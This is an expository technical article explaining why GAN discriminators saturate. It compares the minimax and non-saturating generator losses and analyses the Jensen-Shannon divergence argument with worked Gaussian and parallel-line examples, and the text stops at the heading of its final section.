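# Why GAN discriminators saturate, and what the Jensen-Shannon divergence argument explains

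## How a GAN trains its generator through a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce new data resembling a set of real examples, such as handwritten digits or photographs of bedrooms. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving until the counterfeits pass for genuine money.

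*The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton University's lecture notes on deep learning, contrasts GANs with diffusion models and autoregressive transformers, whose training optimises a fixed objective. A GAN's generator has no fixed objective, because its loss depends on a discriminator that is also changing. The generator can learn only as well as the discriminator's feedback allows, and in practice that feedback sometimes almost disappears as the discriminator becomes accurate.

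### The two networks

The generator g turns random noise z, drawn for instance from a Gaussian distribution, into a sample x = g(z). Repeating this with many values of z produces a distribution of samples. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) describes this distribution as implicit, meaning that we can sample from it but usually cannot compute how probable a given image is under it. That rules out maximum likelihood, the most familiar way to fit a probability model, because it works by raising the probability that the model assigns to the training examples. The discriminator instead compares the generator's distribution with that of the training data, using only samples from each. Once training ends, the user can discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

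The discriminator's last layer produces an unbounded number a(x), the logit. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range between 0 and 1:

D(x) = sigmoid(a(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x)))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds about 0.0003. Two samples can therefore have clearly different logits and nearly identical probabilities.

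The discriminator learns by adjusting its parameters to maximise

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(g(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real samples x in the left-hand term and over noise z in the right-hand one, and log is the natural logarithm. Apart from the sign and a factor of one half, this is the cross-entropy cost of any classifier with two classes and a sigmoid output, as Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out. The only peculiarity is where the data come from: one batch of real examples labelled 1, and one batch of generator output labelled 0.

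A real sample that the discriminator rates at 0.9 contributes log 0.9, or −0.105. The same sample rated at 0.01 contributes −4.6, so confident mistakes lower V sharply. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything scores V = −1.386. V reaches its maximum of 0 only when the discriminator outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated data.

### Alternating updates

The generator appears in V only through the right-hand term. In the basic version of the game it learns by lowering the quantity that the discriminator learns to raise. In principle one could train the discriminator to its optimum after every small change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this as too expensive, and added that on a finite dataset it would lead to overfitting. Their algorithm alternates instead:

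1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real examples. Holding the generator fixed, change the discriminator's parameters a little in the direction that increases V. Repeat this k times.
2. Draw a fresh batch of noise vectors. Holding the discriminator fixed, change the generator's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the generator's loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used k = 1, one discriminator step per generator step, because it required the least computation. They reasoned that the discriminator would stay near its optimum if it started there and the generator changed slowly. Goodfellow's later tutorial recommends updating both networks simultaneously, one step each. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*.

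"Holding the discriminator fixed" means that its parameters do not change during the generator's step. The generator's loss still depends on the discriminator's output, so the derivatives have to pass back through the discriminator to reach the generator.

GAN training is a game rather than an ordinary minimisation, because each network's loss depends on both sets of parameters but each update changes only one set. In a game, gradient steps can fail to reach the balance point. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) gives an example in which one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0, but gradient steps circle around it. If both players move at once with step size η, each round multiplies the squared distance from the balance point by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards and the combined size of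 the gradients grows. A GAN can therefore fail to settle while both networks have large gradients, so bad samples alone don't prove that the generator's gradient vanished.

### The generator's gradient as a product

To see where the signal can vanish, follow one noise vector z through the system. The generator's parameters, written θ, determine the sample x = g(z). The sample determines the logit a(x). The logit determines the loss, which can be written ℓ(a). (The two losses in common use, the minimax loss and the non-saturating loss, differ only in the choice of ℓ.) The chain rule for derivatives then gives

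gradient of the loss with respect to θ = ℓ′(a) × ∇ₓa(x) × ∂g(z)/∂θ

and the full gradient is the average of this product over many draws of z. The factors are:

- **The loss slope, ℓ′(a).** This is a single number per sample: how much the generator's loss changes when the logit changes slightly.
- **The logit gradient, ∇ₓa(x).** This is a list with one entry per coordinate of the sample, for an image one per pixel value. Each entry records how the logit would respond if that pixel became slightly brighter.
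- **The generator's Jacobian, ∂g(z)/∂θ.** This is a table recording how every coordinate of the sample moves when each parameter of the generator moves.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, use the same chain rule but write it in terms of the probability D, so the gradient of D with respect to the sample appears as a single factor. Substituting D = sigmoid(a) splits that factor into the slope of the sigmoid, which becomes part of the loss slope, and the logit gradient. The split matters because the two parts can shrink for different reasons.

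Suppose a generator has one parameter, θ, and produces a sample with one coordinate. If the loss slope is −0.5, the logit rises by 2 for each unit the sample moves, and the sample moves 3 units for each unit of θ, then the gradient is −0.5 × 2 × 3 = −3, and gradient descent increases θ. The gradient shrinks to −0.006 if the loss slope shrinks to −0.001, but also if the loss slope stays at −0.5 and the logit gradient shrinks from 2 to 0.004. The size of the final gradient therefore doesn't show whether the loss slope or the logit gradient made the signal weak. Much of the confusion about GAN saturation comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

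The two cases also call for different remedies. When the loss slope is small, the logit still rises in some direction as the sample moves, so its gradient still shows how to improve the sample, but the loss multiplies that gradient by a tiny number. A different loss can restore the scale. When the logit gradient is zero, the discriminator's score is flat around the sample, and no choice of ℓ helps because the slope of ℓ is multiplied by zero.

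The generator's Jacobian can also be small, but it depends only on the generator, so improving the discriminator does not change it directly. The Jacobian does require that the generated sample can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Goodfellow notes that ordinary backpropagation therefore rules out generators with discrete outputs, such as words.

Goodfellow compares this setup to an unusual kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives both a reward for each sample and the gradient of that reward. The generator's loss does not use the training data directly, so the generator learns about real images only through the discriminator. In the formula above, this information reaches the generator through the loss slope and the logit gradient.

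### Comparing distributions and measuring samples

The usual explanations of a vanishing signal concern whole distributions rather than single samples. The support of a distribution is the set of points where its probability lies. For continuous quantities, density is the probability per unit of length, area or volume. Probability spread evenly over an interval of length 2 has density 0.5 inside the interval and 0 outside, and the interval is its support. Some distributions have no density in the space around them. For example, probability spread along a curve on a sheet of paper has no density per unit of area, because the curve has length but no area.

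The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution q stands in for another distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = sum over x of p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

with an integral in place of the sum when p and q are densities. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, while a generator produces 40% cats, 40% dogs and 20% formless blurs. The real distribution's support contains cats and dogs, and the generator's support contains blurs as well. Then KL(real‖generated) is log(0.5/0.4), about 0.223. The blurs add nothing to this figure, because their real probability is zero. In the other direction, KL(generated‖real) includes the term 0.2 × log(0.2/0), which is infinite. If the generator improves until only 1% of its images are blurs, the 0.223 falls to 0.010 and the infinite value stays infinite.

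The direction of the KL divergence therefore matters, as does any mismatch in support. As Arjovsky and Bottou describe, KL(real‖generated) penalizes a generator extremely heavily for leaving out part of the data and very little for producing obvious fakes, while KL(generated‖real) does the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, central to the usual account of GANs, stays finite because it compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two.

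Experiments on image GANs often evaluate a trained generator with one of two scores computed from its samples. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score, which passes generated images through an image classifier called Inception. The score rises when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence between the label probabilities for one image and the average label probabilities over all generated images, and it doesn't use real images. Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones. It extracts Inception's internal features from both sets of images and fits a Gaussian to each set of features. FID is the squared distance between the two Gaussians, computed from their means and covariances, so lower is better.

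A very low FID does not guarantee that two distributions match. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) illustrates this with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1 and a flat distribution between −√3 and √3. They have the same mean and variance, so comparing fitted Gaussians, as FID does, shows no difference. In practice, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that held-out real photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, score 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower even though their images are clearly distinguishable from real ones.

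### A better classifier and a worse teacher

Goodfellow suggests that the discriminator is in some ways more like a teacher than an adversary, because it shares what it has learned about the data with the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou report, however, that the generator's updates get consistently worse as the discriminator improves. This is surprising because both the teacher analogy and the theory suggest that a stronger discriminator should help, and they note that one would therefore expect to train it as close to its optimum as possible before taking a generator step. In the extreme case, according to McAllester's lecture slides *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2017), the discriminator "wins", its own loss becomes exponentially small, and no gradient remains to guide the generator.

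In the tutorial, Goodfellow argues that GANs work by estimating the ratio between the density of the real data and the density of the generated data, and that this estimate is correct only when the discriminator is optimal. He therefore thinks it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, and that a vanishing gradient should be fixed by using a loss whose gradient does not vanish rather than by weakening the discriminator. He also concedes that extra discriminator steps, which this view would seem to favour, do not usually bring a clear improvement in practice.

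Goodfellow's remedy changes the loss slope in the product above. This is enough if the logit gradient stays informative as the discriminator improves, but it fails if the logit goes flat around the generated samples. A discriminator can therefore become better at classifying samples while giving the generator a less useful gradient.

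## Why a confident sigmoid output weakens the generator's gradient

A discriminator that confidently rejects a sample assigns it a probability D on the flat lower end of the sigmoid curve. The output is saturated when D is so close to 0 or 1 that changing the logit barely changes D. Saturation has no sharp threshold, but the sigmoid's slope, D(1 − D), measures its degree. The slope is 0.25 when D is 0.5 and roughly D when D is close to 0, so at a probability of one in a million it is about one millionth.

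A saturated discriminator output weakens the generator's gradient under some losses but not others. The gradient contains the loss slope ℓ′(a), where a is the sigmoid's input, and the loss can either keep the sigmoid's flatness in that slope or cancel it.

### The two losses and their slopes

Under the minimax loss, the generator minimises log(1 − D). Under the non-saturating loss, it minimises −log D. Both losses fall as D rises, so both push the generator towards samples that the discriminator rates as real. Substituting D = sigmoid(a) and differentiating gives:

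- Minimax: ℓ(a) = log(1 − sigmoid(a)) = −log(1 + e^a), so ℓ′(a) = −e^a / (1 + e^a) = −sigmoid(a)
- Non-saturating: ℓ(a) = −log sigmoid(a) = log(1 + e^(−a)), so ℓ′(a) = −e^(−a) / (1 + e^(−a)) = −(1 − sigmoid(a))

Differentiating in two stages gives the same results and shows why they differ. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to D is −1/(1 − D), which is close to −1 for a rejected sample. Multiplying it by the sigmoid's slope, D(1 − D), gives −D, which is close to 0 because the sigmoid is flat there. The slope of −log D is −1/D, which becomes very large in magnitude as D approaches 0. Multiplying it by D(1 − D) cancels the small factor D and leaves −(1 − D).

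| Logit a | D | Slope of the sigmoid | Minimax loss slope | Non-saturating loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | −0.0067 | −0.9933 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | −0.999955 |

At a logit of −10, the non-saturating slope is about 22,000 times the minimax slope for the same discriminator and sample. If the generator raises the sample's logit from −10 to −5, the minimax loss falls by 0.0067 and the non-saturating loss by about 5.

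Each loss is flat at one end. At a logit of +5, the slope is −0.9933 for the minimax loss and −0.0067 for the non-saturating loss, the reverse of their values at −5. The name "non-saturating" therefore refers only to samples that the discriminator rejects. Goodfellow explains the asymmetry by comparison with ordinary classification, where cross-entropy works well as a training cost because it flattens only once the classifier has the right answer. The discriminator minimises this cost, but a minimax generator maximises it, so its loss is flat when the generator is doing badly. The non-saturating loss fixes this by having the generator minimise a cross-entropy in which generated samples are labelled "real".

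### What the original paper recommended

In the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that log(1 − D) saturates early in training, when the generator's samples differ so clearly from the data that the discriminator can reject them with high confidence. They advised training the generator to maximise log D instead, or equivalently to minimise −log D. They noted that this keeps the game's fixed point and gives much stronger gradients early in learning.

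Goodfellow's tutorial describes the non-saturating game as a heuristic motivated only by ensuring that each player has a strong gradient while it is losing. This game is no longer zero-sum, so one value function can't describe both players. The theoretical results about the minimax game don't automatically carry over, and the non-saturating loss corresponds to a different divergence.

The tutorial also describes a third generator loss, proportional to −e^a, which reproduces maximum likelihood if the discriminator is optimal. Its slope is also proportional to −e^a, so it flattens at negative logits just as the minimax loss does. But its corresponding divergence is KL(real‖generated), not the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A flat slope on rejected samples is therefore not evidence that the Jensen-Shannon divergence in particular is responsible.

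This is still the usual account of the early gradient. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, presents the minimax update first, then replaces it with the log D version for the reason given in 2014. Tekalp (2026), in *Image Modeling*, likewise describes the non-saturating loss as the solution to vanishing gradients. The table above supports that claim for the slope of the loss. Whether the logit gradient also avoids vanishing is a separate question, which a simple example can answer for one case.

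### Two Gaussians far apart

Let the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and let the generated data follow N(m,1). The generator shifts its noise z by θ, so g(z) = z + θ, and θ currently equals m. It should learn to bring θ to 0.

For a fixed generator, the discriminator's objective at each point x is p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D), where p_data and p_g are the two densities. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues derived:

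D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The corresponding logit is the logarithm of the density ratio, log(p_data(x) / p_g(x)). For the two bell curves the constants and the x² terms cancel:

a(x) = −x²/2 + (x − m)²/2 = −mx + m²/2

The logit is a straight line with slope −m that crosses zero halfway between the two means. Its slope stays the same even far to the left or right, where D flattens out.

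The sample at the centre of the generated distribution, x = m, comes from z = 0 and has logit −m²/2. The discriminator, and therefore its logit line, stays fixed during the generator's step. The sample moves exactly as far as θ does, so the generator's Jacobian is 1 and the gradient is the loss slope times −m.

| Mean m | Logit at x = m | D at x = m | Logit slope | Minimax gradient | Non-saturating gradient |
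|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | 0.000335 | −4 | 0.00134 | 3.9987 |
| 10 | −50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | −10 | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 10.0 |

Both gradients are positive, so gradient descent correctly lowers θ under either loss, but by very different amounts. With a step size of 0.1 and m = 4, the non-saturating loss moves θ from 4 to 3.6, while the minimax loss moves it only to 3.99987. Moving the generated data further away makes the logit steeper, but the minimax gradient still shrinks because sigmoid(−m²/2) falls far faster than m grows.

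Averaging over all generated samples makes the weak gradient less severe for m = 4, but it does not fix the minimax loss. The average minimax gradient is about 0.137, roughly a hundred times the value at the centre, and half of it comes from the 2.3% of samples that land on the real data's side of the midpoint. For m = 10, the average is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, and half of it comes from samples that occur about once in 3.5 million draws. An ordinary training batch would contain none of these samples, so the generator would usually receive a gradient far smaller than this average.

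### Which GAN the criticism fits

Where the discriminator D is flat, the strength of the generator's gradient depends on the generator's loss. The 2017 paper that introduced the Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability, plotted D for two separated Gaussians to show that a "traditional GAN" has vanishing gradients where D is flat. Researchers have used this example as evidence against GANs in general. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) redrew the plot and added the two generator losses. The minimax loss is flat over the generated samples, while the non-saturating loss is steep there and flattens only over the real data, where generated samples no longer need a strong gradient.

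Fedus and colleagues conclude that many criticisms of the "standard GAN" apply only to the minimax version. The non-saturating version better deserves that name. They report that the code accompanying the original paper implemented both losses and used the non-saturating one for the published experiments. The public code for two influential successors, DCGAN (a convolutional GAN for images) and the improved GAN of Salimans and colleagues, contained only the non-saturating loss. The confusion is understandable because the algorithm printed in the 2014 paper shows the minimax update, and the recommendation to change it takes up only a few sentences.

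Fedus and colleagues write that the generator's loss recovers a strong gradient even when the discriminator has almost none. This is true of the discriminator's probability D, but not of its logit. In the example with m = 4, the slope of D at the centre of the generated data is −0.00134, while the slope of the logit is −4. The sigmoid flattens the logit's slope, and the logarithm in the non-saturating loss recovers it.

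### The gradient as a difference of scores

Papers from 2026 state the contrast between the losses in a more general form, using scores. In statistics, the score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density with respect to the sample, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest in proportion to its current value. Since the optimal logit is log p_data(x) − log p_g(x), its gradient is the score of the real data minus the score of the generated data. Tekalp gives this identity for the log-odds of D, which is another name for the logit. Multiplying by the loss slope and the generator's Jacobian yields

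gradient with respect to θ = average of w(x) × (s_g(x) − s_data(x)) × ∂x/∂θ

where s_g and s_data are the two scores. The weight w(x) is D(x) for the minimax loss and 1 − D(x) for the non-saturating loss. In the Gaussian example, s_data is −x and s_g is m − x, so their difference is m at every point, and the weight alone separates a gradient of 0.00134 from one of 3.9987.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting*, use this form to motivate APEX, a method for generating images from text in a single step without a discriminator. They object that the weight vanishes when samples are highly realistic. This can be true only of the non-saturating loss's weight, 1 − D, because the minimax weight, D, vanishes when samples are obviously fake. Even for the non-saturating loss, the objection is too broad, because 1 − D approaches zero only at points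 that are far more probable under the real distribution than under the generator's. When the two distributions match, D and 1 − D are both 0.5, and the gradient vanishes, as it should, because the two scores cancel.

APEX replaces the weight with a constant, so a discriminator's confidence no longer affects the size of the signal. *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) extends the method to video, with a coefficient that depends on how much noise has been added but not on the individual sample.

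An ordinary GAN can also have a constant weight if the generator's loss is the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses. This sum, log(1 − D) − log D, equals −a, so its slope with respect to a is −1 everywhere. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) shows that with an optimal discriminator the sum equals KL(generated‖real). In the Gaussian example, it would give a gradient of m for every sample.

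The score form holds only if both distributions have positive densities around the generated samples. If the real data have zero density there, log p_data is minus infinity and its gradient is undefined. The generator's gradient then depends on whatever logit the trained network happens to learn in that region.

### Where a different loss cannot help

Switching losses changes very little near the balance point of the game, because both losses have a slope of −0.5 at a logit of 0 (first row of the table of slopes). *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses a minimal GAN in which the real and generated distributions are each a single point, and proves that simultaneous gradient descent with the non-saturating loss does not converge locally. The parameters tend to circle the balance point, much as in the xy game described earlier. The non-saturating loss was designed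 to give a strong gradient to a generator that is far behind, which doesn't guarantee that training will settle later.

A flat logit limits the generator's gradient more directly. In the Gaussian example with m = 10, suppose we replace the optimal discriminator with one whose logit is 25 for every x below 4, falls linearly to −25 at x = 6, and stays there. This discriminator classifies almost every sample correctly, and its objective V, like the optimal discriminator's, is within 0.00001 of the maximum of 0. But its logit has no slope at x = 10, so the generator's gradient there is zero, even though the slope of the non-saturating loss with respect to the logit is almost exactly −1. The discriminator's objective doesn't prevent this, because V depends on the logit's value at each sample, not its slope.

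*Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, conflates the two problems. It describes a perfect discriminator whose gradient approaches zero at almost every data point, then presents −log D as the way to avoid vanishing gradients. This solves the problem described only if the vanishing gradient is that of D, the sigmoid output, and the logit's gradient is still nonzero.

An experiment by Fedus and colleagues suggests that overtraining the discriminator can do harm even with the non-saturating loss. They placed synthetic data along a line in a higher-dimensional space and trained a linear generator against a discriminator with one hidden layer. Five discriminator updates per generator update did not make the gradient vanish. With 100 updates, the generator fitted the data worse than with 1, 5 or 10, averaged over 1,000 runs. A small loss slope is unlikely to be the cause,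 since the slope of the non-saturating loss approaches −1 as the discriminator rejects samples more confidently. But the experiment compared only the final fit, so it cannot show whether the cause was a flat logit or something else, such as the unstable updates that the non-saturating loss can also produce.

The logit can also slope the wrong way. Suppose that in the modified Gaussian example it rises by 0.5 per unit beyond x = 6, reaching −23 at x = 10. The discriminator still rejects a sample there with near certainty, but the non-saturating gradient is now −0.5, so gradient descent increases θ and pushes the generated data further from the real data. The minimax loss gives the same wrong direction, but its gradient is only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ in size, so the generator would barely move. The non-saturating loss therefore strengthens misleading gradients as well as useful ones. The discriminator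 is slow to correct such an error because its own objective has a slope of only about 10⁻¹⁰ with respect to the logit at that sample. If the logit kept rising at the same rate, the sample could drift another 46 units before the discriminator rated it as likely to be real as fake.

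## The Jensen-Shannon divergence and its constant value without overlap

The usual explanation of the vanishing gradient starts from the fact that, when the discriminator is optimal, its objective V equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and generated distributions, minus a constant. The JSD is at its maximum, log 2, whenever the two distributions do not overlap, no matter how far apart they are.

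### From the optimal discriminator to the divergence

The Gaussian example used the formula for the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

An unrestricted discriminator's output at one point doesn't limit its output at another, so it maximises V one point at a time. If p and q are the two densities at a point and y is the discriminator's output there, the derivative of p log y + q log(1 − y) with respect to y is p/y − q/(1 − y). When p and q are both positive, this derivative decreases as y goes from 0 to 1 and is zero at y = p/(p + q), so the maximum is there.

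The formula also holds where only one density is zero. If q = 0, for example, only p log y remains, and it is highest at y = 1. Where both densities are zero, V does not depend on D, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there.

The next step is to put D* back into V. Let p_mix = (p_data + p_g)/2 be the equal mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = ½ × p_data/p_mix and 1 − D* = ½ × p_g/p_mix, so each logarithm in V splits into a density ratio and −log 2. Averaging the density-ratio terms gives two KL divergences:

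V(D*) = KL(p_data‖p_mix) + KL(p_g‖p_mix) − 2 log 2 = 2·JSD − 2 log 2

where JSD = ½ KL(p_data‖p_mix) + ½ KL(p_g‖p_mix). Goodfellow and colleagues derived this in 2014, and textbooks from 2026, including Chen and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still present it in the same form. If the distributions match, the JSD is 0 and V is −2 log 2, or −1.386, the score of a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere.

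Since p_mix is at least half of p_data, the ratio p_data/p_mix never exceeds 2, and its logarithm never exceeds log 2. The same is true of p_g, so the JSD is at most log 2. It reaches this limit only if each distribution has zero density wherever the other has positive density. V is then 0, the value for a perfect discriminator.

*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives the JSD in a way that explains this limit. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we draw a real sample or a generated one. The JSD is the mutual information between the sample and the coin, which is how much seeing the sample reduces uncertainty about the flip. A fair coin has log 2 of uncertainty, or one bit, so no sample can remove more than that. Once the origin of every sample can be identified, moving the distributions further apart cannot raise the JSD.

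Some papers leave out the factor ½. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) define the divergence as the sum of the two KL terms, which has a maximum of 2 log 2. But they report a maximum of log 2, which matches the version with the ½ that Arjovsky and Bottou used in their earlier paper. The omission looks like a slip, but it can make a reader's calculation wrong by a factor of two.

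### Overlap without distance

A distribution on three points shows what the JSD measures. Let the real data have probabilities (½, ½, 0) and the generated data (0, ½, ½). The mixture is (¼, ½, ¼), and

KL(p_data‖p_mix) = ½ log(½ / ¼) + ½ log(½ / ½) = ½ log 2

The other KL term is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is ½ log 2, about 0.347. The optimal discriminator outputs 1, ½ and 0 on the three points, so it can identify the source of a sample from either distribution with certainty half the time and can only guess otherwise.

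The calculation did not use the positions of the points, so the JSD is 0.347 whether they lie at 0, 1 and 2 or at 0, 1 and 1,000. If the generator moves its stray half of the probability from 1,000 to 0.001, very close to the real point at 0, the JSD does not change. It drops to zero only when that half lands exactly on 0.

The JSD between continuous distributions is similarly unaffected by a change of scale. Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, note that the divergences in a class that includes the JSD keep the same value when the same invertible linear map and shift are applied to both distributions. For example, multiplying every coordinate by 1,000 multiplies all distances by 1,000 but doesn't change the JSD.

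The JSD does respond when probability moves between existing points. If the generated probabilities in the three-point example change from (0, ½, ½) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the JSD falls from 0.347 to 0.211. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that p_g converges to p_data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and p_g changes in small steps that improve the objective. The objective is convex in p_g, so it has no plateau in that space. Even when the distributions are disjoint, transferring a little probability onto the real data lowers the JSD. But a generator network changes its parameters θ, and a small change in θ typically moves every sample a short way and usually cannot move 1% of the probability somewhere distant. The JSD can therefore stay constant under small changes in θ without contradicting the proof, which concerns small changes in p_g.

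### Two parallel lines

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou gave the standard example of a JSD with no useful slope. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1. The real data are the points (0, z), which fill a vertical segment in the plane. The generator has one parameter, θ, and produces g(z) = (θ, z), the same segment shifted sideways by θ. To match the real data, it should learn θ = 0.

Neither distribution has a density per unit of area, so the formula for D* needs some care. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the JSD always exists because one can measure both densities relative to the mixture. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) likewise states the optimal value for densities relative to any common reference measure. If θ is not zero, half of the mixture lies on each segment. Relative to the mixture, the real data have density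 2 on their own segment and 0 on the other, and the generated data the reverse. Both KL terms are then log 2, so

JSD(θ) = log 2 if θ ≠ 0, and 0 if θ = 0

The JSD is 0.693 at every θ except 0, where it is zero. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at θ = 0, where the function jumps and has no derivative. A generator at θ = 0.001 is a thousand times closer to the answer than one at θ = 1, but the JSD is the same for both and doesn't show which way to move. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the segments, by contrast, is |θ|.

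The JSD would remain log 2 even if the generated segment crossed the real one at an angle, because the single point they shared would have zero probability under either distribution. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for surfaces of any dimension below that of the surrounding space, however close the surfaces are, provided that they do not line up along a stretch and that each distribution spreads its probability continuously over its surface. Image GANs may be in this situation because their generators usually map a few hundred noise values into a space with thousands of pixel values.

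Zhao works through the even simpler case of two point masses at 0 and t, and argues that nothing is mathematically wrong with the JSD. It is a valid divergence, and its value correctly indicates that the distributions are perfectly distinguishable. But that value is the same for every nonzero t, so its gradient gives the generator no direction to move in.

### Separated but still overlapping

Two bell curves are never disjoint, however far apart they are, because each has positive density everywhere. Explanations of saturation often treat "far apart" and "disjoint" as the same thing. If the real data is again N(0,1) and the generated data is N(m,1), their JSD has no closed formula, but Nielsen and Okamura prove that it rises strictly with m, with a positive derivative at every m > 0. It approaches log 2 as m grows but never reaches it.

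A short argument bounds how far below log 2 it is. The shortfall, log 2 − JSD, is the average uncertainty about a sample's origin that remains after seeing it. When the optimal discriminator outputs D, that uncertainty is −D log D − (1 − D) log(1 − D), which is at most 2 log 2 × √(D(1 − D)). Substituting D* and averaging over the mixture gives

log 2 − JSD ≤ log 2 × ∫ √(p_data(x) p_g(x)) dx

The integral measures overlap: it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for disjoint ones. One minus the integral is the squared Hellinger distance, as Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi (2020), in *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs*, define it, and *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) proves an equivalent bound for general distributions. For the two bell curves, √(p_data p_g) is a bell curve centred at m/2 and multiplied by exp(−m²/8), so the shortfall is at most log 2 × exp(−m²/8). Numerical integration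 gives the actual values:

| Separation m | JSD | Shortfall from log 2 | Bound on the shortfall | Slope of the JSD in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.356 | 0.420 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.693146 | 0.00000086 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000022 |

At m = 10 the JSD looks constant for most practical purposes, but its slope is still positive, so reducing m reduces the JSD. For the parallel lines the slope is exactly zero. The slopes at m = 4 and m = 10 are half the average minimax gradients calculated earlier for the same curves (0.137 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶), consistent with the factor of 2 in the identity.

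Blurring each segment sideways with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives the lines bell-curve cross-sections. The JSD then equals that of N(0,1) and N(θ/σ, 1), because it depends only on the separation in units of σ. Segments 0.1 apart have a JSD of 0.337 if σ = 0.05, and less than one millionth below log 2 if σ = 0.01. As σ shrinks to zero, the JSD approaches log 2 for every nonzero θ and stays at zero for θ = 0. The parallel lines are the limit of this gradual change, so very thin distributions behave almost like disjoint ones.

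### Estimating the divergence during training

The identity holds only for the optimal discriminator, which nobody has in practice. But D* maximises V, so any other discriminator D scores no higher: V(D) ≤ 2·JSD − 2 log 2. Rearranging gives

½ V(D) + log 2 ≤ JSD

The left side depends only on the discriminator's outputs on real and generated samples, so one can compute it during training without knowing either density. Dorent and colleagues also show that the gap is exactly the average KL divergence, over samples from the mixture, between the true probabilities of "real" and "generated" and those the discriminator assigns. In the three-point example, a discriminator that outputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.294, which is 0.053 below the true value of 0.347. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives an estimate of 0 for any pair of distributions.

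Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this estimate while training ordinary GANs on photographs of bedrooms. With a convolutional generator, the samples improved while the estimate rose or stayed constant. When both networks were fully connected, the estimate went up and down regardless of sample quality. Because the estimate often stayed close to 0.69, they concluded that the JSD saturates in practice.

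Because the estimate is a lower bound, a high value is more informative than a low one. A low value could come from similar distributions or from a weak discriminator, whereas a value near log 2 means that the JSD itself is near log 2. However, this holds only for averages over the full distributions, and a discriminator can inflate the estimate on its training examples by memorising them. As an extreme case, Zhao notes that the JSD between a Gaussian and a finite set of samples drawn from it is log 2, because the set has zero probability under the Gaussian. A perfect generator would therefore have the maximum JSD from its own training set. Held-out samples give a fairer estimate, but even then a value of 0.693 could come from disjoint distributions or from bell curves ten standard deviations apart.

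The bound also affects what the generator learns. With an imperfect discriminator, a minimax generator lowers the JSD minus the gap. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out that it can do this by reducing the JSD or by widening the gap. If the cautious discriminator from the three-point example stays fixed and the generator can choose any probabilities, matching the real data exactly gives an estimate of −0.255, with a true JSD of 0. Putting all the probability on the first point, which the discriminator rates at 0.9, lowers the estimate to −0.658, although the true JSD is 0.216. The generator's loss therefore favours the worse distribution. For this reason, the paper recommends training the discriminator close to its optimum, where the gap is small.

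## The argument that a well-trained discriminator leaves the generator no gradient

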